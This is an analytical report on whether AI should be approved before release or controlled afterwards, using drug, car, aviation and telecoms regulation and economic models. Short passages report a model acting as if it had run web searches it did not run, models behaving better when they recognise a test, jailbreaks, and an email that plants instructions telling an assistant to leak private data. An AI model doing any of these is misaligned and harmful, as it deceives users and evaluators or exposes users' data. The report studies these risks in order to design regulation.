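# Approving AI systems before release or intervening afterwards

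## The two designs and the risks that testing misses

Governments control risky products in two basic ways. Under ex ante approval, nobody may release a product until an authority has permitted it. Under a standing power to intervene, makers may release products without permission, but an authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw them afterwards. In the United States, medicines mainly follow the first design and cars the second.

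The choice is less settled for artificial intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, found that AI companies still managed most risks voluntarily, while a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues had already set out both designs as options in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. One option was to require a licence to release such a model, and the other was to give a supervisory authority the power to find and punish breaches of safety standards.

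### A licence for drugs, a recall for cars

The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), as it now stands, bars anyone from putting a new drug on the interstate market without an approved application. The law followed a disaster that *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, recounts. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of a liquid drug for strep throat after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but not the toxicity. The drug contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Today a drug company tests a compound for toxicity and dosage, runs several phases of trials that can involve thousands of patients, and then waits 6 to 10 months while a team at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results.

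A carmaker does not need a regulator's approval before selling a car in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards, but according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025), it does not certify that vehicles meet them. Under a system called self-certification, the maker certifies its own vehicles, with a duty to use "reasonable care", and may then sell them. If a safety defect is found later, the maker must report it to NHTSA and to owners and provide a remedy, and NHTSA can require a recall.

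The two designs differ in what happens if the authority does nothing. A drug stays off the market because it needs approval before it can be sold, while a car stays on the road unless the authority intervenes.

Forms of intervention differ mostly in how much procedure comes first. Before making a formal order, an authority normally gives notice and hears the maker. US drug law requires both when the government withdraws an approval. An emergency order takes effect at once, before a full investigation or hearing. The same law allows the health secretary to suspend an approval immediately if he or she finds an "imminent hazard to the public health", with an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary may not delegate that power. Informal intervention is pressure without a formal order, such as a request, a warning or a private meeting.

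*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a regulator of AI developers and includes the whole range, from voluntary commitments and published advisories to sanctions and emergency investigations. In one mode, the regulator must wait ten rounds between sanctions but can open an emergency investigation at any time. Informal pressure is harder to study than either kind of order because it often leaves no public record. It may also work best when the regulator can back it with an order. Carmakers decide on most US recalls voluntarily, before NHTSA becomes involved, according to the *Recalls* page of the road-safety group Dori Saves Lives. The agency's power to compel a recall is presumably part of the reason.

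Most real regimes mix the two designs. Car standards exist before any car goes on sale, and NHTSA approves one group, the makers of replica vehicles, in advance. Regulators also monitor drugs for years after approving them. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020 later needed some safety action, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. That share is probably high because these drugs took a fast route to market, but *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites a figure of about one third for significant safety actions among all new therapeutics approved from 2001 to 2010. Complete withdrawal is much rarer. *How safe are new drugs?* counted 22 withdrawals among 528 new drugs approved in Canada over two decades.

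Drugs already go through approval in several stages, and these numbers show that new risks still turn up regularly afterwards. This is a reason to doubt that staged approval of AI would minimise unexpected new risks after approval, as some supporters of licensing hope and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues. Any regime therefore has to decide how much of its protection comes before release and how much after.

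### Why some AI harms show only in use

A deployment-only risk is a harm that pre-release testing could not reasonably reveal because it depends on real use. This excludes the many problems that surface late only because the tests were poor. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such problem at OpenAI, whose GPT-5.1 model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers later took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, had the newer model write the next reply, and audited the results. That audit would have caught the new fault before release, so the fault was not a deployment-only risk.

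Performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict what happens in the world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Better test design can reduce the gap but has not removed it. This is partly because models can often tell a test from real use, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, and mislabelled about 5% of real conversations as tests.

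Beyond that general weakness, four causes push harms past the release date.

**Rare failures at large scale.** If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, a test of n conversations contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing it, and a 95% chance would require roughly 30 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 700 million as the combined number of weekly users of leading AI systems. A service with that many users would produce the failure about 70 times a week even if each user held only one conversation.

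Extrapolating from test results narrows this gap somewhat. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to draw out a bad response, and found that the highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. They could then use small samples to forecast failures at up to about a thousand times the tested volume. But such a forecast covers only behaviours that someone has thought to measure, on queries like those in the test.

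**Adversaries who keep searching.** A test team has a fixed number of people and a deadline. After release, anyone can look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for as long as the model is available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps, although attacks have become harder. Attacks can also exploit the setting in which a model is used. Anderljung and colleagues describe an email that looks harmless to its reader but contains instructions for an AI assistant to send out the user's private data. People can also find weaknesses without meaning any harm. Years after OpenAI first released GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

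This cause is a particular problem for approval, because a certificate that a model resisted every known attack in March is little evidence that it would resist an attack someone invents in June.

**Systems that change after release.** An approved drug has a fixed formula, but an AI provider can change its service on any day. It can alter the model itself or the hidden instructions, content filters, search tools and request-routing software around it. Developers who build on the model add their own tools and put it to new uses. Phrasing can matter too: users found that asking a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that capability increasingly comes from what happens after training, through extra computation per answer and software that turns a modest model into an agent that can use tools. Rules that apply to the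 trained model miss much of this added capability.

Outsiders may not know that a model has changed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the model name deepseek-chat available from May 2024 while it moved through several versions of the underlying model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one in the safety documents. They propose that certain changes, such as a new capability, a measurable drift in behaviour or a replaced component, should trigger disclosure or a new evaluation. This would in effect reopen the approval stage each time the product changed enough. The threshold is hard to set, because a provider that must seek clearance for every filter update will be slow to fix a dangerous filter.

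**Harms that build up slowly.** Some effects develop over months of use and don't appear in any single conversation. Early evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and a small share of them show patterns of greater loneliness. Institutions can also change gradually. The report describes signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing, and a profession that stops hiring junior workers will have too few senior ones many years later. The evidence here is thinner than for the other causes, partly because the harm takes so long to appear. A standing power to intervene also works poorly against these harms, because there is no incident to react to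 and people may depend on the product by the time the data are available.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any regime can err by allowing a harmful product or by stopping a safe one. Elixir Sulfanilamide is a clear case of the first error. The second differs between the two designs. Under approval, a refusal or a queue keeps a good product from people who would have benefited. Under a standing power, the error is a wrongful stop, an order that halts a product safe enough to stay in use.

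Real cases are seldom clear-cut. In 2013 the leukaemia drug ponatinib left the US market because of life-threatening blood clots, and it returned two months later because its benefits outweighed the risks for a narrow group of patients, according to *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*. Whether the suspension was a mistake depends on what the authority knew at the time and what those patients took instead during those two months.

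With the same evidence, a stricter threshold stops more harmful products but also more safe ones, and a looser threshold lets more of both through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same trade-off over time as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work and acting late leaves people exposed to harm. Requiring approval before release delays some products that never needed it, while relying on a power to intervene afterwards allows some harm before the regulator acts.

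### Five questions for every case

How well a regime handles risks that appear only in deployment depends on who detects the harm, how long the response takes, whether the harm and the release can be reversed, what legal authority exists, and how much damage a wrongful stop does.

Scattered individuals are often the first to detect a drug's harms. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that case reports, rather than formal studies, were the best evidence behind 71% of the withdrawals. With AI, by contrast, the strongest evidence of how a model will behave comes from private usage data that only developers hold, according to Williams and colleagues. Outside testers also face contractual obstacles, since six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied had terms that restrict benchmarking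 or may discourage it.

Then there is the response lag, the time from the start of a harm to the moment an intervention takes effect. For drugs launched after 1960, Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of three years between the first report of an adverse reaction and the first withdrawal. The full lag was longer, because patients may suffer harm well before anyone publishes a report. Faster reporting did not bring faster withdrawal either, which suggests that detecting a harm and deciding to act on it are separate delays. (The study covers only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so it cannot show how often authorities never acted at all.)

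Intervening after release may not undo harm already done, and it may not reach every copy of the product. A recall may fix a faulty airbag but do nothing for a driver whom the airbag has already injured. Between 2013 and 2015, US recalls of fewer than 10,000 vehicles reached 67% of them, while recalls of more than a million reached only 49%, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). How much of a product a company can withdraw varies even more for AI. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall open weights, which are model parameters published for download. Weights shared with a restricted group can also spread beyond recall. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

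Legal authority determines which of these responses an official can order. US drug law expressly allows regulators to withdraw approval based on evidence that emerged only afterwards, so they can act on risks that the trials missed. An authority without such a provision has to rely on informal pressure or on a statute written for another purpose.

The harm from wrongly stopping a product depends on who relies on it. Onakpoya and colleagues write that drug withdrawals can deprive patients of an effective treatment, reduce makers' revenue and weaken public confidence in medicines. A general-purpose AI model may serve programmers, students and hospitals at once, so an order aimed at one dangerous use can take the model away from everyone else. Narrower measures reduce this harm but don't eliminate it because, as Anderljung and colleagues observe, nearly every attempt to block bad uses of AI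 also hinders good ones.

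## When testing first beats acting later: the main arguments

A hypothetical example shows when the delay from approval does more harm than intervening later would allow, and when it does less.

### A worked example over 24 months

Suppose a product is good with probability 0.9 and bad with probability 0.1. A good product benefits society by 10 a month and a bad one harms it by 60 a month. Approval before release takes 3 months, lets every good product through and catches half of the bad ones. A standing power to intervene removes a bad product L months after release, where L is the response lag.

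Under approval alone, a product that passes is on the market for 21 months. Good products add 0.9 × 10 × 21 = 189, and the bad ones that slip through subtract 0.05 × 60 × 21 = 63, for a total of 126. With immediate release and later withdrawal, good products add 0.9 × 10 × 24 = 216 and bad ones subtract 0.1 × 60 × L, for a total of 216 − 6L. Using both approval and withdrawal gives a total of 189 − 3L.

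| Months until withdrawal (L) | Release, then withdraw | Approval and withdrawal | Approval alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 204 | 183 | 126 |
| 9 | 162 | 162 | 126 |
| 15 | 126 | 144 | 126 |
| Never | 72 | 126 | 126 |

Adding an approval stage to the power to withdraw a system loses 27 through delay and prevents 3L of harm, so it is worthwhile only if L exceeds 9 months. If withdrawal has no effect, perhaps because nobody notices the harm or because the developer has published the model's weights, releasing first is worth only 72, while approval is worth 126. In this example, giving up the power to withdraw never helps, however good the approval stage is.

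Withdrawing a bad product does not always undo the harm it has caused. Let K be the extra, irreversible loss each time a bad product is released. This adds 0.1K to the average loss under release first and 0.05K under the combined regime. With a lag of 2 months, the combined regime is 21 worse before K is counted, so it becomes the better choice once K exceeds 420. A bad product does that much ordinary harm in seven months, so the irreversible loss need not be catastrophic to justify testing first.

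The result depends heavily on the assumption that approval catches half of the bad products, which is unlikely for risks that appear only in deployment. If approval caught one bad product in ten, K would have to exceed 2,580 rather than 420. If it caught none, approval would cause a loss of 27 from delay and bring no benefit, however severe the harm.

Suppose the authority also permanently stops one good product in ten after 2 months. Each of these mistakes loses 22 months of benefit, so the expected value of releasing first falls by 19.8, from 204 to 184.2. If the authority lifts the mistaken orders after a month, the expected loss is only 0.9. Investigating for another month before every stop would allow about 6 in continuing harm. That is worthwhile if it prevents half of the permanent mistakes, but not if the mistakes last only a month anyway. On these figures, quick orders are better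 if a quick review follows, and slower orders are better otherwise.

Wrongful stops also happen under the combined regime, and an approval body can make its own mistakes, so wrongful stops don't by themselves make approval more attractive. Refusing one good product in ten would mean a loss of 18.9. But these figures leave out two further losses from wrongful stops. People who have reorganised their work around a product may lose more than 10 a month when it disappears, and a developer who expects wrongful stops may not build the next product.

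### Testing for as long as the evidence requires

The example fixes the length of testing at 3 months. In *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018), the length depends on the evidence instead. A product is either good or bad for society, and q is the current probability that it is good. Before launch, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare can at any moment permanently abandon the product, launch it, or keep testing at a fixed cost per unit of time. After launch, the testing costs end, and society gains for as long as a good product is on the market or loses for as long as a bad one is. Evidence continues to arrive, perhaps at a different rate, and the planner can permanently withdraw the product at any time.

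The evidence is a noisy signal that drifts upwards for a good product and downwards for a bad one. Every movement of the signal changes q, and the planner's best policy consists of three fixed thresholds, with s ≤ z ≤ S:

- Before launch, abandon the product if q falls to s, launch it if q rises to S, and keep testing in between.
- After launch, withdraw the product if q falls to z.

A product therefore needs better evidence to enter the market than to stay on it. In the worked example, a month on the market breaks even when 10q = 60(1 − q), or q = 6/7 (about 0.86). The planner would withdraw the product only once q fell somewhat below that, because a product in use keeps producing evidence and might still prove to be good.

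In the model, a private firm pays for the tests and earns the same income from a good product as from a bad one, because consumers cannot recognise the harm. Without regulation, it would therefore launch at once and never withdraw. The firm also does not capture all the benefits of a good product. A vaccine, for instance, protects people who never paid for it. The size of this uncaptured benefit largely determines which legal tool works best.

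Liability makes the firm pay damages for as long as a bad product is on the market. If the firm captures the whole benefit of a good product, damages equal to the full harm lead it to choose the same thresholds as the planner. If it captures only part of the benefit, full damages lead it to give up on testing and withdraw products too early, so the best damages are lower than the harm.

Withdrawal regulation lets the firm launch when it likes, but an authority removes the product once q falls to a set level. Henry and colleagues compare this with liability, where damages are set so that the firm chooses to withdraw at the same level. The firm still behaves differently before launch. Under withdrawal regulation it pays no damages, so it expects more profit from a launch and is slower to give up on testing. In the case they focus on, it also launches on weaker evidence than it would under liability.

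Authorization, as they use the term, combines the two designs this report compares. The authority decides whether to allow a system's launch and whether to withdraw it later, but the firm still decides how long to keep testing.

### Why they want approval to be lenient

The argument for leniency is that an authority can refuse a product but can't make a firm keep testing one. A high approval standard makes testing longer and success less likely, so the firm may drop a product whose benefits would have gone mostly to other people. Setting the standards for approval and withdrawal slightly below the planner's ideal does little harm, because small departures from an optimum make outcomes only slightly worse. The benefit from the extra testing it encourages is larger than that harm.

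Where the uncaptured benefit is small, the firm instead spends too much on testing weak candidates in the hope of getting one approved, because it doesn't bear the losses from a bad product. If approval is the authority's only tool, its standard should then be stricter than the ideal. If courts can also award damages, the authority can keep its standard at the ideal level because the damages discourage the excess testing. In the best mix of all three tools, the approval standard is therefore either ideal or more lenient, and there is no liability once the uncaptured benefit is large enough.

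"Lenient" here means less strict than a planner who ran the tests would require, so a lenient standard could still be demanding. The match with real regimes is also loose, though it is closest for aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its certification work to industry, and the Boeing 737 MAX went from first flight to certification in only 394 days. But drugs take about twelve years on average to go from pre-clinical testing to approval, which is hard to call lenient. Henry and colleagues reply that surveillance after approval is weak and that research subsidies reduce the need for leniency. A match also does not show that existing practice is wise, since two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, before the US government grounded the model.

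It is unclear how far the result carries over to AI. A general-purpose AI model may well bring large benefits that its developer doesn't capture, which is a reason for leniency. But the basic model assumes that harm accumulates steadily and ends with withdrawal, and that the authority sees the evidence at the same time as the firm. In an extension where harm arrives as a single event, damages no longer prompt the firm to withdraw, because the harm has already happened. The authority has to force the withdrawal instead. A large irreversible loss would presumably also require more evidence before launch, as it does in the worked example.

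### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

Everyone in that model draws the same conclusion from the same evidence. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) drops this assumption because even pioneers of AI disagree widely about its risks. In its model, the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator doesn't know by how much.

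The model has two periods. In the first, the developer releases an algorithm either to everyone or to a limited group of users, as in a regulatory sandbox, where a firm tries out a product under supervision. In the second, the results are in and the algorithm goes to everyone or comes off the market. Each user gains a benefit u and suffers an expected harm h. Each person's use also does some expected harm e to every member of society, for example by making fraud easier. If there are N people, and the developer's own exposure to the harm is small enough to ignore, immediate release to everyone is right when

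u − h ≥ N × e.

The developer leaves out most of the right-hand side and also underestimates e.

When the condition fails, a limited test can still be worthwhile because it may show that the algorithm is safer than society feared. A test on m people produces useful evidence with probability (m/κ)^α, where α is less than 1 and κ is the number of testers needed to make useful evidence certain. If α is one half, a test on 1% of κ has a 10% chance of producing it. The best test size balances the value of the evidence against the harm done during the test. Risks that appear only in deployment correspond to a very large κ. When κ equals the whole population, only general release is sure to reveal the problem, and a sandbox loses much of its value.

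Economists would normally tax such harm. A tax equal to the actual damage, which is in effect what liability imposes, works well if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects to pay almost nothing and releases its system too widely.

The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects. But an optimistic developer expects good results from the test, and so wants to run it on too many people. To correct for that, the regulator would have to charge optimists more, which would give developers a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. A single rate for everyone has to suit the average developer, so it generally produces tests of the wrong size.

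Capping the number of users in the test avoids the problem. Every developer in the model wants a larger test than is best for society, so each one tests on as many users as the cap allows, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any developer believes. After the test, the regulator permits general release or orders withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this policy achieves the best outcome available. It also works when a developer cannot pay for more damage than its revenue covers, a limit that weakens taxes on actual harm even if everyone agrees about the risk. The case for intervention is stronger when users overlook harm to themselves, such as a weaker memory, because they will pay full price for a product that is bad for them.

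These conclusions rely on the regulator's estimate of the risk, which the model uses to measure welfare, so a regulator who misjudges the risk will set the wrong cap. The model also assumes that no developer is more worried than the regulator, which may not be true of every AI company. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic chose to restrict the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as a real case of the testing they describe. They cover irreversible release only briefly, by removing the second period from the model, which leaves a choice between permitting and forbidding release. That removes the value of any test, although in practice a developer could run a contained test before an irreversible release.

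### How well drug-style approval fits AI

Both models assume that the regulator can tell what the product is, learn the test results and prevent an unapproved release. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell ask whether these assumptions hold for frontier models. They define approval regulation as required testing plus a veto based on the results, and they trace its success with drugs to conditions that developed over decades. A molecule is a definite object, and the FDA knows about each trial because the company must register the drug first. Specialists know where to look for harm, such as liver damage, and how to measure it. Insurers help with enforcement because they generally don't pay for unrecognised treatments. A drug company also has future products to submit, so it has good reason to maintain a good relationship with the regulator.

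Frontier AI meets few of these conditions so far. A regulator can combine evidence from thousands of patients who take the same drug, but evidence about one version of an AI model may not apply to the next. The company that deploys a model may affect its risks as much as the developer does, yet it often knows less about the model and has fewer resources for testing. Approval at release may also come too late. A failed drug does no harm in storage, but a thief can use a trained model that its developer decided not to release.

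The most serious difficulty is that regulators may be unable to estimate the probability of AI harms, or even to list the harms in advance. Experts can probe a model for weaknesses, but they tend to test for problems somebody has already imagined. Bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had the same limitation and didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Even established regulators also have trouble with supervision. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 but had completed only 26 of them five years later, according to a count that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

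Approval is still possible, in their view. Frontier training is expensive, which may keep the number of developers small, and computing providers can notice a very large training run. Testing methods may also improve, as the FDA's standards developed along with pharmacology.

*Certified Safe* instead bases its scheme mainly on aircraft certification, and the scheme would meet some of these objections. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The application would cover the model's details, a timetable, expected capabilities and security measures. The regulator would monitor training, and during it the regulator and developer would agree on requirements for that particular model and an experiment to demonstrate each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" setting out the legal conditions of use, along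 with duties that continued after release.

Requiring permission before training deals with theft better than a drug-style decision at the end could, and because models vary, requirements written for each one work better than a single fixed list. Neither feature solves the measurement problem. The proposal lists among its main challenges choosing the requirements, designing reliable experiments, preventing unapproved use inside the company, and avoiding a computation threshold that picks out the wrong models. The threshold problem has probably grown because, as Ansari points out, capability can be added after training.

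The record of aircraft certification is also less clear than the proposal suggests. The proposal credits the FAA's process for limiting deaths in American commercial aviation to two since 2010, but that count leaves out the 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad in aircraft the FAA had certified.

Malgieri and Pasquale, two legal scholars whom Carpenter and Ezell list among the supporters of licensing, argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to justify a system before deploying it, rather than injured people having to prove their case afterwards. This argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is strong where victims are scattered and can't see how a system treated them. It is weaker for risks that appear only in deployment, because a developer can prove a system is safe only if a test for the harm exists. Without one, the regulator must either refuse every application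 or accept evidence that misses the danger.

### Threats in place of orders

In the worked example, every month cut from the response lag is worth 6 when the product is released first. A warning that works within days would therefore be valuable, even if it had no legal force. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends this kind of informal intervention for industries that are changing quickly, where the facts are unclear. He finds it much harder to justify in settled industries.

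Brito's *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014), the main reply to Wu's argument, sets out his reasoning at length. Wu argues that if an agency makes a formal rule for a new technology, the rule might be based on poor information and last for many years, and lawsuits would leave everyone uncertain in the meantime. If the agency does nothing, the industry's practices will become fixed without any public say. A warning letter, speech or private meeting is faster and more flexible than a rule, and the agency can usually take it back.

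One of his examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), who told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including access to the applications of a user's choice. The FCC later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. The company agreed within a month to follow Powell's principles and pay $15,000.

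Brito thinks the same case shows what is wrong with threats. Madison River admitted no wrongdoing, the FCC had no rule against what it did, and a federal court later held that the commission lacked authority in a similar case involving Comcast. He compares such threats to a protection racket. He argues that businesses can't plan if officials can make up demands as they go along. Agencies also don't have to choose between a premature rule and doing nothing, he says, because they can open inquiries, hold workshops and, in urgent cases, make emergency rules.

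Brito is persuasive about the harm that agencies' threats can do. A company can in theory ignore a warning, but then the warning achieves nothing, and if the company does change its behaviour, a mistaken warning does damage. Courts offer limited help because they have tended to treat FDA warning letters as too preliminary to review, though the agency has in some cases advised government buyers to avoid the recipient until the matter is settled. It is less clear whether agencies retract mistaken threats. Brito says Wu offers no evidence that they do, but Brito's own view, that officials will stand by a threat to protect their reputations, is also a guess.

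Brito's main case is Buckyballs, sets of small, powerful magnets sold as a desk toy from 2009. Children swallowed the magnets and suffered blocked intestines. After the Consumer Product Safety Commission raised the matter with the maker, the company added packaging warnings to keep the product away from all children and carried out a voluntary recall. Brito blames the commission's threats for eventually driving the company out of business. But the injuries were real, so it isn't clear that stopping sales was wrong. A better objection is that the commission settled the question through informal pressure, without a hearing where someone had to weigh the injuries against the toy's value.

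*Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) worries more about threats that an agency never follows up. About 25 years earlier, the FDA had relied on informal statements to deal with computerised medical devices, and it kept that approach as computing changed completely and the statements became outdated. Cortez argues that such a stopgap can become permanent because interest in regulation often revives only after a tragedy. He prefers the FCC's handling of the internet, because the commission turned its early threats into binding rules, although it did not adopt the formal rules until 2010, after Powell spoke in 2004.

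Cortez would allow threats only as a short first step towards binding action. He suggests that an agency afraid of regulating too early could instead experiment with the timing of its rules. The FDA has since tried something similar with software. In *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, he describes initiatives that shift some of the agency's scrutiny of digital health products from before they reach the market to afterwards, and from individual products to the firms that make them.

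## Telecoms: general authorisation, 5G near airports and the removal of Huawei equipment

In 2002, European telecoms law moved most of its scrutiny from before market entry to afterwards, long before the FDA tried something similar with software. Until then, governments could require a company to get an individual licence before it ran a network, although a 1997 European Union directive had already given priority to lighter schemes. The *Authorisation Directive* (2002) replaced individual licences with a "general authorisation", which *Directive 2002/20*, EU Monitor's summary of the law, calls the main innovation.

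### Notify and start

Under the general authorisation, a government may ask a new operator for a short declaration giving its name, contact persons, a description of the service and an expected start date. The operator may then begin without waiting for a decision from the regulator, which may not demand most kinds of compliance information as a condition of entry. The operator must still meet conditions, which governments can choose only from a fixed list.

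Radio frequencies and telephone numbers are the main exception. Governments may still grant individual rights to use them, for instance to avoid harmful interference, and the regulator normally has six weeks to decide on a frequency and three on a number. So anyone may set up a mobile operator without permission, but the operator needs a licence before it can transmit on most mobile frequencies. This division seems sensible, because engineers can predict before launch that two transmitters on one frequency will interfere with each other, while poor service shows up only in operation, when the regulator can order the operator to fix it.

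Article 30 of the European Union's *European Electronic Communications Code* (2018) sets out regulators' current powers. A regulator that finds a breach must normally notify the operator and hear its side. It can then fine the operator and order it to end the breach. It can shut the operator down or withdraw its frequencies only for serious or repeated breaches, after milder measures have failed.

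Article 30(6) lets the regulator skip these steps and take "urgent interim measures" before reaching a final decision. It must have evidence of a breach that poses an immediate and serious threat to public safety, public security or public health, or that risks serious economic or operational problems for other operators or users. The regulator must give the operator a reasonable opportunity to respond and propose remedies, but the article sets no deadline for this. The regulator may then confirm the measures for up to three months, and extend them for up to three more if its enforcement procedure is still running. The operator can appeal to an independent body that considers the merits of the case, but the measures normally stay in force during the appeal.

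A 2009 amendment to the 2002 directive introduced the time limit, which caps the damage from a mistaken order. In the worked example earlier, permanently stopping one good product in ten after two months caused a loss of 19.8. If each of those orders lapsed after six months, the loss would be 5.4.

Article 30(6) applies only to breaches, so regulators cannot use it against an operator that causes harm unless one of the operator's conditions is broad enough to cover that harm. Regulators can amend the conditions, but they must normally consult for at least four weeks first. This leaves a gap for risks that appear only in deployment, because nobody is likely to have written a condition against a harm that nobody foresaw.

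The European Commission's proposed *Digital Networks Act* (2026), published in January, would barely change the urgent power. It would keep the trigger, the two three-month periods and the appeal. The operator would get "the opportunity" to respond instead of "a reasonable opportunity", and the power would not override separate rules on satellite frequencies. The larger change is from directives to a regulation, which the Commission wants so that the rules apply uniformly in every member state, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

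Entry would change a little more, because an operator could notify one national regulator and receive a "single passport" for several countries. The proposal repeats that no operator needs a decision before it starts, but it also requires the regulator to confirm the authorisation within a week and lets the operator begin "once the notification is confirmed". This adds a short wait that the present system does not have, and the text does not explain what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Agence Europe's *Industry and BEREC question added value of European passport* reported that both industry representatives and BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, have doubted the passport's value. One worry is that it could weaken enforcement, because the regulator that took the notification would be the main one to punish breaches, even if the harm was in another country.

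### What the FCC examined before 5G, and what it left open

Frequency use is the part of telecoms that still requires prior approval, so it is a fair test of how well approval catches problems. Satellites in the United States had long used a range of frequencies called the C-band to send programmes to broadcasters. The FCC's *Expanding Flexible Use of the 3.7 to 4.2 GHz Band* (2020) opened the part between 3.7 and 3.98 GHz to mobile networks, and the FCC then auctioned the licences for about $81 billion.

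Aircraft use the neighbouring band, from 4.2 to 4.4 GHz, for radio altimeters. These bounce a signal off the ground to measure the aircraft's height, mainly below 2,500 feet, and both pilots and automatic systems depend on them for landing in poor visibility. A 5G transmitter can disturb an altimeter in two ways. Some of its signal may leak into the altimeter's band, or the altimeter may fail to filter out a strong signal that stays within the transmitter's own band. The FCC could deal with leakage by setting limits for transmitters. The poor filtering was in altimeters already on aircraft, which the aviation regulator, the FAA, had approved when the neighbouring frequencies were quiet.

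The FCC considered the risk of interference with altimeters and left a gap of 220 megahertz between the two services, double the minimum that Boeing and another aviation commenter had discussed. It also considered tests by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), an aviation research body. These simulated an aircraft at 200 feet with many other altimeters nearby and 5G signals across the whole new band and slightly beyond it. The altimeters began to give wrong heights at signal levels between −51 and −21 decibels relative to a milliwatt per megahertz. This 30-decibel range means that the most sensitive type failed at a thousandth of the power that the least sensitive could tolerate.

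The mobile carrier T-Mobile commissioned the consultancy Alion to critique these tests. Alion objected that AVSI had found the interference levels at which altimeters fail but had not checked whether an aircraft would ever encounter them. It also said that two altimeter types had failed because of the other altimeters in the simulation, before any 5G signal was added, and that AVSI had to adjust the scenario. Alion added that the simulated 5G signal leaked more than FCC rules would allow. The FCC agreed that the tests did not show that harmful interference was likely under reasonable scenarios, and found its own limits sufficient. It cited no altimeter tests of its own.

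Alion's criticisms of the AVSI study were fair, but they did not show that altimeters were safe from interference. The FCC partly conceded this when it agreed that "further analysis is warranted" on why there was any potential for interference. It encouraged companies to form an industry group and left the analysis to them. It set no deadline, did not make the launch of 5G depend on the result, and told the aviation industry to take "appropriate action, if necessary". The FCC kept a power to demand stricter limits if a transmitter's leakage caused harmful interference, but that power did not cover interference caused by an altimeter's weak filter.

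The further analysis came out in October 2020, according to a letter on the website of AOPA, the association of aircraft owners and pilots. It was the report of a committee that the standards body RTCA had formed that April. The report found that 5G in the new band would cause harmful interference to altimeters on every type of civil aircraft. In a filing that December, GAMA (2020), which represents makers of smaller aircraft, and other groups called it the only completed study to use data from the mobile industry, altimeter makers and aviation together. They asked for the new licensees to take protective measures, but did not ask the FCC to abandon 5G in the band.

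The risk could therefore be found before any carrier switched on a transmitter. A few months of joint testing produced strong evidence of it even before the auction, but by then the FCC had given its approval. Eleven aviation companies and groups had petitioned the FCC to reconsider in May 2020, and NBAA (2021), the business-aviation association, listed the petition as still pending a year later. On 7 December 2020, the day before bidding opened, 15 associations asked the FCC to suspend the auction, according to the RNT Foundation's *Aviation Groups Call for Halt of FCC Spectrum Auction Affecting Radar Altimeters* (2020). The FCC went ahead. That was probably the last chance to change the terms easily, because afterwards the carriers had paid for licences based on those terms.

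### Agreements in place of orders

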